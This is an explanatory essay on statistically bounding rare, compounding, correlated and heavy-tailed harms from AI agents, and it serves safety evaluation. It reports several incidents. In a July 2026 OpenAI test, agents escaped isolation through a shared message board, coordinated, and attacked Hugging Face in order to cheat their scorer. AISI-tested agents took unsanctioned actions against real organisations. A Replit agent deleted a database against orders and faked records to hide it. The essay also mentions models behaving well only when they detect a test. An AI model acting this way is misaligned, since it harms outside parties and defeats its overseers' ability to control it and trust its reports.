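Suppose an agent could empty a company's account only by finding a password, logging in to the payment system, raising the transfer limit and sending the money, in that order. If it has a 10 percent chance of completing each stage, it completes all four in 1 run out of 10,000. A tester who ran the whole task 400 times would have a 96 percent chance of never seeing it succeed.

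In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method for estimating such small probabilities. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain how it works. Testers divide the task into milestones. At each one they start the agent from a prepared state, as if it had already passed the earlier milestones, and measure how often it passes the next. They then multiply the results:

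P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 given M1) × … × P(Mk given Mk−1).

In the example, 100 runs at each of the four stages would produce about ten successes per stage, and the estimate for the whole task would typically be off by about 64 percent. A tester would need about 24,000 runs of the whole task to match that precision. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly divides attacks into steps, but uses a language model to estimate how often attackers would succeed at each step.

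Phuong and colleagues used a fallback method to estimate the probability of success at stages that the agent never passed. A human expert went through the agent's options for its next action, from most to least probable, and picked the first that seemed to make progress. Picking the action in position i multiplied the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even the agent's own first choice halved the estimate, and ten easy steps that the agent would have taken anyway reduced it to about 1 in 1,000. When Højmark and colleagues tested this method, its estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the agents' real success rates.

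### What a failed attempt erases

The milestone method estimates the chance of success in one run, but a deployed agent may try many times. In the preprint *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that the risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, as if the company changed all its passwords after each failed login. Under full retention, the agent keeps every stage it has passed and loses only the failed attempt.

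Suppose the task has k stages, each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability p, and the agent makes B attempts in total. Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a run can start at about B points and has probability p^k at each, so the risk is about B × p^k. Under full retention, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them, so if Bp is small, the risk is about (Bp)^k/k!.

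The table shows the risk for four stages with p = 0.001. The middle column is for an agent that keeps its progress only when it has passed the second stage.

| Attempts | Full reset | One checkpoint halfway | Full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 million | 4 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | 99% |

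With 100 attempts, keeping progress makes the harm about 40,000 times as likely. Under full reset, ten times as many attempts bring ten times the risk. Under full retention, they bring up to 10,000 times the risk, until it gets close to 1. (The last two figures in the right-hand column come from an exact calculation because Bp is no longer small.)

This difference affects any forecast from half-hour episodes to a week. Suppose each action by the developer's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the next of four stages, and the agent keeps its progress until the run ends. It would complete all four stages in about 1 half-hour episode out of 4.5 million, so a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly find no harm. If the deployed agent restarted every half hour and lost its progress, the risk over a week would be about 1 in 13,000. If it ran all week without restarting, it would average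 17 successes and need only four, so the risk would be over 99.99 percent.

The hazard rises steeply during the week because the agent has fewer stages left to complete, even though no action becomes more likely to succeed. Restarts prevent this rise only if they erase the agent's progress, and they can't undo a stage such as emailing out a password.

### What forty failures can certify

In tests of dangerous capabilities, the agent's success is the harmful event, so a record with no harmful events is one in which every attempt failed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take such a record from the 2024 study by Phuong and colleagues. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", two early Gemini models each failed all ten of their unaided runs at every milestone, or forty attempts per model. From this, Phuong and colleagues calculated that a single complete trial had less than a 1 in 2,700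 chance of success. That limit is Bayesian and assumes beforehand that all success rates at each milestone are equally likely. It doesn't cover repeated trials.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead ask how many attempts the agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1 percent. If all four stages share the same success rate, the upper bound on that rate at 97.5 percent confidence is 8.8 percent, because the chance of 40 failures at that rate is 0.912^40, or about 0.025. Unequal rates that fit the record can't give a larger product. The chance of four successes in a row is therefore at most 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000.

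Under full reset, the four successes can end at any of B − 3 points, so the risk is at most B − 3 times this figure. This bound stays at or below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. Adding the probabilities this way slightly overstates the risk, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts.

Under full retention, the same record supports a limit of only 10 attempts. At a success rate of 8.8 percent, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8 percent in 10 attempts and 1.2 percent in 11. All these limits count single attempts at a stage. A complete trial runs from the start until the first failure or the end of the task, so it can include several attempts. Under full reset, the corresponding limit is 166 complete trials.

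The next table shows how the number of certified attempts changes with how often the testers run the agent at each of the four stages. Only the full-reset figures need no computer-assisted proof.

| Failures at each stage, with no successes | Attempts certified under full reset | Attempts certified under full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

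Doubling the number of tests raises the limit 11 to 15 times under full reset, but slightly less than doubles it under full retention. In the last row, 160 failed tests certify only 37 attempts if the agent keeps its progress. The difference is even bigger for large deployments. To certify that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 failed tests under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

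The reset rule also determines which stages are worth testing. Suppose an agent has 10,000 attempts with p = 0.001, and keeps its progress only after the third of four stages. If it reaches the fourth stage with a reasonable number of attempts left, it will almost certainly pass, because it can keep retrying that stage. The risk therefore depends almost entirely on the first three stages, which the agent must pass in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for large numbers of attempts and rare harms, the most efficient test divides its runs equally among stages like the first three and uses hardly any on stages like the fourth.

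### The assumptions behind the certificate

Like the bounds for single failures, these limits require independent runs, a constant success rate at each stage and a number of runs fixed in advance. They also depend on several assumptions about the task and the agent.

Milestone estimates require a task with only one route and a fixed order of stages. Højmark and colleagues studied what happens when that requirement isn't met, using ten tasks in command-line work, programming, logic and mathematics. Most of the runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, then compared the whole-task success rate with the milestone estimate. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the right order, the whole-task rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside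 the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

The agents had reached correct answers by routes that the milestones didn't include. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose stages depended closely on each other, so the error could be larger on open-ended work. For example, an agent debugging code can often fix the faults in several orders, and an agent trying to get money may have more than one way to do it. For a dangerous task, an estimate that is too low makes the agent look safer than it is.

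Each failure must also erase as much progress as the reset rule assumes. If an agent can save a note about which passwords it has tried, it keeps some of its progress after a supposedly full reset, and the figure of 169 attempts no longer applies. Every attempt must count towards the limit, so an agent that writes a program to try 1,000 passwords in a single action has made 1,000 attempts.

The most important assumption is that the prepared states are at least as favourable to the agent as the states it will reach in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. The chance that the next attempt succeeds must be no higher than the success rate at that stage in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the deployment. Limiting the average chance isn't enough, because a hidden condition shared by all attempts could mean that if one succeeds, the rest are likely to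 succeed too.

A tester might set up the third stage as a tidy directory with the right password in a file. An agent that reached that stage by itself might have worse notes, in which case the certificate would overstate the risk. But the agent might also have an open login session, a better idea of how the system works, or a method it learned from 50 failures, and the certificate could then greatly understate the risk.

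Testers can't easily check this. Højmark and colleagues sampled starting states from runs in which the agent had passed the previous milestone on its own, but no such runs exist when an agent never passes a milestone. The two Gemini models never passed a stage without help, so nobody knows what state they would have started the next one in. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore present their figures as conditional calculations and make no claim about the Gemini models' actual risk.

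### Small errors in the same direction

Harm can also build up without stages. Suppose an agent orders stock for a warehouse once per half-hour episode. Its orders miss the ideal amount in either direction, typically by about 100 units (one standard deviation), and the staff accept any error of up to 300. On average, though, it orders 1 unit too many, a drift of 0.01 standard deviations per episode.

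After n episodes, the drift has added n units. The random errors partly cancel out, so their total is typically about 100 × √n units. The two totals are about equal at 10,000 episodes, and after that the drift is usually larger. One agent running continuously reaches 10,000 episodes after about 30 weeks.

To detect the drift, a tester could average the errors over many independent episodes and check whether the average is above zero. If the test may raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time and must find a real drift 80 percent of the time, the number of episodes it needs is

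n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/d)²,

where d is the drift in standard deviations. The number 1.645 comes from the limit on false alarms and 0.842 from the required chance of detection. For d = 0.01, the tester needs about 62,000 episodes, roughly six times as many as the drift takes to outgrow the noise. The factor of six is the same for a drift of any size, because both numbers are proportional to 1/d².

The developer's 1,000 episodes would detect this drift about 9 percent of the time, hardly more often than they would produce a false alarm. The smallest drift they could detect 80 percent of the time is about 0.08 standard deviations. A drift of that size adds up to more than the noise after about three days of continuous use. A test of this size can therefore miss drifts that would become obvious within a few weeks.

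The calculation assumes that the errors in different episodes are independent. If a supplier's faulty price list pushes many orders in the same direction, the errors cancel out less, and the tester needs more episodes to distinguish a lasting drift from a temporary one. The calculation also assumes that nothing corrects the drift. In a real warehouse, the shelves would eventually fill and somebody would reduce the orders. Drift is more dangerous without such a check, as when an agent occasionally grants a user slightly more access than necessary and nobody reviews the permissions.

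### Measuring the state of the world

A test that counts violations discards most of the information about drift. In the warehouse example, an agent with no drift exceeds the 300-unit limit on 1.35 orders in 1,000, and the drifting agent exceeds it on 1.39. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a tester who counts only orders over the limit needs about 4.2 million episodes to detect the drift, compared with 62,000 for a tester who records the size of every error. Also counting orders that are too small makes the drift even harder to detect, because the drifting agent makes fewer of those and the total barely changes.

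Better measurement can further reduce the number of episodes needed. If most of the 100-unit error comes from unpredictable demand, the tester could compare each order with the best order possible given the information available at the time. Suppose this cuts the random error to 10 units. The drift is then 0.1 standard deviations, and about 620 episodes are enough. The developer's 1,000 episodes would have been enough if the graders had recorded the difference between the two orders instead of a pass or a fail.

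A tester also needs to know what an agent without drift would do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running the same task repeatedly to establish a normal range of variation, and treating behaviour outside that range as drift. It warns that a good overall success rate can hide severe instability in some places. Such a range can catch an abrupt change, but almost all of the warehouse agent's individual orders would fall inside it. Detecting that agent's drift requires comparing averages. If the baseline is also estimated from a sample, the tester needs about 124,000 episodes of each agent instead of 62,000 of one.

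All these tests measure one episode at a time and start the next from a clean state. The tester can total the errors afterwards if they only add up, but if an early error changes what happens later, the tester has to keep the altered files or records and let the agent continue from them.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers and music notation, and asked for an edit followed by its reverse. One task was to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing reference answers. Each edit took place in a fresh session, so errors could carry forward only through the document.

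After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25 percent of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Scores after two edits predicted the final scores poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. If each further pair of edits had preserved the same share of the content as the first pair, the final scores would have been about 41 and 39. This extrapolation underestimates the final score of every model in the study, so a short test would have exaggerated the damage here. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so the losses weren't a steady drift like the warehouse agent's.

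Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring gradual decline in *SlopCodeBench*, which has agents write a program and then repeatedly extend their own code. Hidden tests check whether the program works. The researchers separately measure how much of the code's complexity is in functions that are already complicated. A higher share makes the code harder to change, and this share rose in 77 percent of the projects. Some test scores also fell, but a program can pass every test while its code becomes harder to maintain. Telling the agents to write better code improved their initial code but didn't slow the decline.

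Measuring the state only works if the tester chose the right thing to measure. Someone who tracks stock levels won't notice that the agent is gradually widening access permissions. Counting violations has a similar weakness, but a grader who reads the whole transcript can notice a harm that nobody listed in advance.

In deployment, the time available to detect a drift depends on where its effects accumulate. Suppose 1,000 agents each manage a separate warehouse. If the developer records every error and combines the data, the fleet takes 31 hours to supply the 62,000 episodes needed to detect the drift. Each warehouse's excess stock takes about 30 weeks to outgrow the noise. If all 1,000 agents order for the same warehouse, the excess outgrows the noise after five hours, but detection still takes 31.

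## Failures with a shared cause

The bounds so far assume that test episodes are independent, and the figures for whole fleets also assume that deployed agents fail independently. Either assumption can be wrong while the other holds. When some test episodes tend to have the same result, the record contains less information than its length suggests. When deployed agents tend to fail together, the same harm rate produces fewer but larger incidents. A test that repeats a few situations can have the first problem even if the deployed agents later work for unrelated customers and fail independently. The results of 1,000 unrelated test tasks can be independent even if one faulty update could make every deployed agent fail.

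### Repeated tests of similar situations

Suppose the developer's 1,000 episodes came from 40 templates, each run 25 times with different names and figures. An agent that safely handles one version of a fake-invoice task will probably handle the other 24 safely too. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two episodes from one template are no more alike than two from different templates, and 1 if they always have the same result. With m episodes per template, dependence multiplies the variance of the estimated harm rate by the design effect:

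1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 13, and the 1,000 episodes give as much information as about 77 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate per episode rises from 0.3 percent to about 4 percent.

| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective sample size | Rough upper bound per episode |
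|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 806 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 294 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 7.2% |

Running the same templates more often hardly helps. However many times a template is run, its episodes count as no more than 1/ρ independent episodes. With a correlation ρ of 0.5, the 40 templates therefore provide the equivalent of at most 80 independent episodes, even if the developer runs a million. Running 1,000 different templates once each would provide the equivalent of 1,000.

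These bounds are rough because the design effect describes variance, while the upper bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. If a few templates cause harm in half of their episodes and the rest never do, ρ is about 0.5 and an exact calculation gives a bound of 3.6 percent. If the templates' harm rates follow a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is about 2 percent. The developer saw no failures, so it can't tell from these results which assumption is closer to the truth or what ρ is. It has to estimate ρ from something more common, such as uncorrected errors.

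Graders can be just as repetitive. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each of 250 answers ten times under three prompts. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical model that ignored this correlation gave 95 percent intervals for how often a judge accepts a wrong answer, and in all 42 settings the rate calculated from human labels fell outside the interval. A developer who has one model grade every transcript ten times therefore gets little protection against that model's mistakes.

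A single decision by the tested model could also determine every result. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts one strategy for all its answers. Together, those answers can provide no more evidence than the strategy does. For example, if a harmful model had an even chance of deciding to behave well throughout the test, finding no harmful answers could at most halve the odds that the model is harmful, however long the test was.

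In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published results that show why the choice of unit matters. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to Cyber Daily, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

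The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 18 runs, so a run with one such action was more likely to have another. About 8 percent of runs had any unsanctioned action, half the 16 percent failure rate that dividing 19 by 122 would suggest. Treating the actions as 19 independent observations would also make the estimate look too precise, with a standard error of about 23 percent of its value. Counting affected runs instead gives a standard error of about 30 percent of the estimate and an upper bound of about 14 percent on the share of runs affected.

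Even the runs may not be independent. AISI's post refers to one challenge, while its technical paper refers to two, according to the extract in Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*. The 122 runs are repeated trials of those one or two challenges, so the upper bound of 14 percent applies to them and not to cyber tasks in general. The bound also combines several models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said the agents' attempts were unsuccessful and that it knew of no resulting harm.

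### Two fleets with the same failure rate

For a deployed fleet, it matters how many agents fail at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any week. In an independent fleet, the agents' failures are unrelated. In a synchronized fleet, a shared cause makes all 1,000 agents fail in one week out of 1,000 on average, and none fail in the other weeks.

| | Independent fleet | Synchronized fleet |
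|---|---|---|
| Average failures per week | 1 | 1 |
| Weeks with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Weeks with ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a first year with no failures | practically zero | 95% |

The synchronized fleet would probably look safer for years. But a support team that can handle ten failures a week, which is enough for the independent fleet, would be overwhelmed when the synchronized fleet failed all at once. Simultaneous failures can also give losses a heavy tail.

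Most real fleets are presumably in between. The design effect applies here too, where m is now the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between two agents' failures in the same week. A correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance of a 1,000-agent fleet's weekly failures by about 11. But two agents with that correlation would both fail in the same week only about once in 91,000 weeks, so someone watching a single pair would be unlikely ever to notice the correlation.

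Single-agent tests can't tell the two fleets apart. Suppose the tester runs one fresh agent each week. Each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, whichever fleet it comes from, and the results are independent. Any given test record is therefore as likely with one fleet as with the other. After 2,995 clean weeks, the tester can bound the failure rate per agent-week at 1 in 1,000 for either fleet, but still doesn't know whether the agents would fail together.

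Running the tests in parallel can weaken the evidence. If the tester runs 2,995 agents from the synchronized fleet in the same week, the shared cause affects either all of them or none. The test then provides only as much evidence as one agent-week, and a result with no failures gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the weekly probability of failure. Parallel testing saves time only if the conditions that could make agents fail together differ between the copies.

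### The argument that single-agent tests aren't enough

The comparison leads to a more general argument:

1. Each test runs one agent by itself from a fresh start, so its result depends only on how likely a single agent is to fail.
2. Agents with the same individual failure rate can fail independently, all at once or in any pattern between these extremes.
3. The chance of a large incident differs enormously between these patterns.

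No number of single-agent tests can therefore show that a large incident is as unlikely as it would be if the agents failed independently, because these tests don't measure whether agents fail together.

Single-agent tests can still put an upper limit on how often large incidents happen. If a fleet of 1,000 agents averages one failure a week, at most a tenth of weeks can have ten or more failures, because a larger share would raise the average above one. By the same reasoning, all 1,000 agents can fail together in at most one week out of 1,000. This limit, called Markov's inequality, holds for any kind of dependence between failures. But it is weak, because it allows the chance of ten or more failures in a week to be nearly a million times as high as it would be if the agents failed independently.

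The same problem can arise within one agent's run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable determines the outcome of a whole campaign, meaning a series of attempts at a harmful task. With probability r, every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. For instance, the company under attack might have a badly configured network that lets every attempt through, or a sound one that blocks them all.

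A tester who makes one attempt in each fresh campaign sees a success rate of r at every stage. If the task has two stages, the tester would multiply these rates and get r². The true probability is r, because success at the first stage guarantees success at the second. If r is 1 in 1,000, the tester would estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000,000.

The limits on multi-stage harms rely on the transport assumption, which rules out such a hidden variable. Under that assumption, the forty failures on "Implement paper" limit the chance of passing all four stages in a row to about 6 in 100,000. If a hidden variable determined all four results, the limit would be 8.8 percent, about 1,500 times as high.

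### Joint tests

One reply is that developers can test agents together. Two agents from the synchronized fleet would be enough, since both would fail in the same week once in 1,000 weeks, compared with once in a million if they were independent. About 3,000 weeks of testing pairs without a double failure would be strong evidence against complete synchronization, provided that the possible shared causes varied from week to week. One double failure would multiply the odds in favour of synchronization by 1,000.

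Testing pairs is less useful if the dependence appears only in large groups. For example, a shared service may work well for two agents and collapse under 1,000, or an agent may join an activity only after many others have done so. The tester then has to run the whole fleet, and each run counts as one test. Bounding the chance of a fleet-wide incident at 1 in 1,000 per week would take 2,995 fleet-weeks without an incident, or about 3 million agent-weeks for a fleet of 1,000. Testing agents together therefore addresses the objection that single-agent tests measure the wrong thing, but it still requires a large sample, and each unit in that sample is now a whole fleet.

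### Barriers between agents

A developer may also know how a failure would spread and be able to stop it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) accept that hardware components can fail independently if they have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. The evidence for independence is then physical, instead of a large sample of failures.

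Some measures for agents have a similar basis. If a developer sends each update to ten agents and waits a week before updating the others, a bad update whose effects appear within that week can make only ten agents fail. A spending limit for the whole fleet can cap financial losses, whatever their cause. Neither measure requires an estimate of how often failures happen, so both are especially useful against rare failures.

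Barriers work only against the routes they cover, and they can fail. If somebody misconfigures an access control shared by a thousand agents, all of them have the same weakness. Separate accounts don't make agents independent if they all run the same model and make the same mistake when they read a certain instruction.

### Different models

Using different models might reduce this last risk. Engineers had the same idea for aircraft software. Separate teams would write several versions of a program from one specification, and the computer would act on the majority result. The system would then fail only if two versions failed at once.

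Butler and Finelli consider three versions, each with a 1 in a million chance of failing each time it runs. If the versions fail independently and run once a second, the chance that at least two fail together in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing can't easily determine the true figure. To show that the whole system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers must show that each pair fails together less than once in a billion hours, which takes as much testing as they were trying to avoid.

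Programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently, because programming errors come from human reasoning and different people can reason wrongly in the same way. In the best-known experiment, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that the multi-version experiments of that period supported their doubts about independence.

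Recent evidence on language models is similar. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared all 703 pairs of 38 models. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program could save by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. After correcting for which characters the answers contained, they counted pairs with fewer shared patterns as more diverse.

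The researchers then gave the models questions from ten benchmarks and counted how often both models in a pair chose the same wrong answer. They adjusted for each model's error rate and for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the least diverse pairs and 0.086 for the most diverse, about half as much but still above chance. Excess agreement barely varied with how similar the models' answers were in meaning, averaging 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar.

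The models answered benchmark questions without tools, so the study doesn't measure how often agents take the same harmful action. But its results make it a poor default to assume that models fail independently. AISI's evaluation is further evidence against that assumption, since models from two companies took unsanctioned action in the same test.

Even a weak correlation between two models' errors can remove most of the expected benefit of adding the second model. Suppose two models check every payment, and each misses 1 in 100 fraudulent payments. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. If the correlation between their misses is 0.1, both miss about 11 in 10,000, so the second model reduces misses about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

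The shortfall is far greater for rare errors. If each model misses one payment in a million and their errors are independent, both will miss the same payment about once in a trillion payments. With the same correlation as before, both will miss one in 10 million. Adding a different model is still worthwhile in both cases, but multiplying the two error rates can greatly overstate its value.

### The Hugging Face incident

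In July 2026, hundreds of agents failed together during OpenAI's tests. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off. It meant to isolate the agents, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared service. Agents using this message board then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

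OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Most seem to have hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on their tasks.

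The agents had much in common before they exchanged any messages. About 95 percent of those involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many also had the same kind of problem, a task that no model had ever solved. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks were unsolved, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if they could reason for longer.

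Training had given the copies similar habits. OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded agents for probing their environment and for communicating through improvised channels. Agents had set up a message board as one of these channels in May. OpenAI erased the messages in early July, after agents had compromised the service, and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had created two new boards about five hours apart. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent behind the main board didn't know about the earlier one. The repetition suggests that removing one unusual agent wouldn't have prevented the problem.

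The messages added another form of dependence because they let agents influence each other. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted on the main board. On 11 July, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and did not join.

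Shared goals may have mattered more than instructions from other agents. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined during the peak hour. By its count, 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, 25 because another agent had given them an assignment, and 21 to help the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications closely. If the classifications are roughly right, the board mostly gave agents a new way to pursue a goal they already had.

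The incident also shows why an average failure rate can be misleading. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 participants would be 3.5 percent of them. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. If these agents had acted independently at the average rate, about 19 would have joined, but more than 90 percent did. They weren't a random sample, since impossible tasks had led many of them to look for ways to cheat. But an upper limit on the failure rate based on the average agent would have been far too low for an agent that had found the board and read about a working attack.

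An agent tested alone could not have joined such a board, because there would have been no messages to read. Single-agent tests could still have detected agents' habit of probing their environment. After the incident, OpenAI built a test for this and found that its production software and instructions can reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if every agent relies on the same instructions, a flaw in those instructions could affect them all at once. OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping and independent controls, so that an attack has to get past all of them.

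The number of participants is also a poor measure of how much evidence the incident provides. The 700 agents read the same messages, so they are not independent observations of how the model behaves. For estimating how often such group attacks happen, the incident is closer to a single observation, although the records contain much more information about how it developed.

The investigation also had a dependence problem. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The researchers found no sign that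 either agent had lied, but they couldn't rule out deception elsewhere in the analysis.

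## When a few incidents carry most of the harm

An agent that causes harm once in 10,000 episodes may be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on how much damage it does each time. Over a given exposure,

expected harm = harm rate × exposure × mean severity,

where mean severity is the average damage per harmful event. Suppose the developer's agent has this harm rate and each event costs an average of $11,000. The expected cost is then $1.10 per half-hour episode. A fleet of 1,000 agents would have about 34 harmful events a week, at an expected cost of about $370,000.

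*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits the harm rate into the probability that the system fails and the probability that a failure gets past the safeguards and harms someone. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes and its safeguards stop nine failures in ten, its expected cost is the same $1.10. The formula leaves out harm from misuse and from systems that work as intended, which Srivastava counts separately.

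### Pareto tails

Two very different agents could both average $11,000 of damage per harmful event. One might fail rarely and cause $11,000 of damage each time, so a developer who knows the failure rate can budget for the damage. The other might fail just as rarely, with half its harmful events costing less than $1,900 and a few costing millions. Only the second agent has a heavy tail. The term describes the sizes of harmful events, not how often they happen, so even daily events can have a heavy tail.

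Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large loss falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) explains. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

for any x above the minimum loss m. The tail exponent α controls how quickly large losses become rare. A loss ten times as large is always 10^α times as rare, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

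The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) notes that a power law has a finite mean only if its exponent exceeds 1, and a finite variance only if it exceeds 2. When the mean is infinite, the average of a growing sample never settles, because new record losses keep pulling it up, even though each loss is finite. If α is 0.8, collecting ten times as many losses typically raises their average by a factor of about 1.8.

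The worst fraction q of incidents carries a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total harm. The table assumes a minimum loss of 1.

| Tail exponent | Mean loss | Variance | Share of harm from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | finite | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | infinite | 66% |
| 0.8 | infinite | infinite | no fixed share |

With a minimum loss of $1,000, an exponent of 1.1 gives the second agent's average loss of $11,000. The worst one-millionth of its incidents cause 28 percent of the harm.

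A sample of 100 such incidents has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of containing none from the worst 1 percent. When that happens, the sample's average will typically be about $3,800, roughly a third of the true mean. The developer can't detect the error from the sample, because the missing incidents are the ones that would have shown how large losses can get. The fleet of 1,000 agents would have no incident from the worst 1 percent in about 71 percent of its weeks. Those weeks would cost around $126,000 on average, so after a month without one of the worst incidents, the developer might set aside far too little money.

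### Severity in short tests

The developer's test found no incidents, so measuring severity would take far more episodes. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer would need a million episodes on average to collect 100 incidents. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one incident from the worst 1 percent, it would need about 3 million episodes, which would take two months with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

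The test's upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the harm rate is the same whether each harmful event deletes a file or causes a $1 billion loss. At that rate, $1 billion losses would average about $3 million per episode. The developer therefore needs separate evidence about severity to calculate an upper bound on expected harm.

Running more tests may not provide that evidence, because testers usually put agents in a sandbox, a closed copy of a real system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite orders to make no changes, and invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. In a sandbox, graders would note the violation and restore the files. In real use, the harm depends on whether a backup exists, how many customers relied on the data and how soon somebody notices. A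 sandbox can measure how often an agent fails, and sometimes how often safeguards stop the failure, but it usually cuts off the consequences that determine how severe the failure is.

### The evidence for heavy-tailed AI losses

Public records of AI incidents rarely contain usable figures for the amount of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, including physical and financial harm, but only in ordered levels of severity. These levels can show that one incident was worse than another, but not by how much, so nobody can use them to estimate a tail exponent for money losses.

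*RiskNet* (2026) found a heavy tail in the number of news reports per incident in a dataset of 54,386 AI incidents, but press coverage is a poor measure of damage. A chatbot's embarrassing reply may attract more coverage than a costly accounting error.

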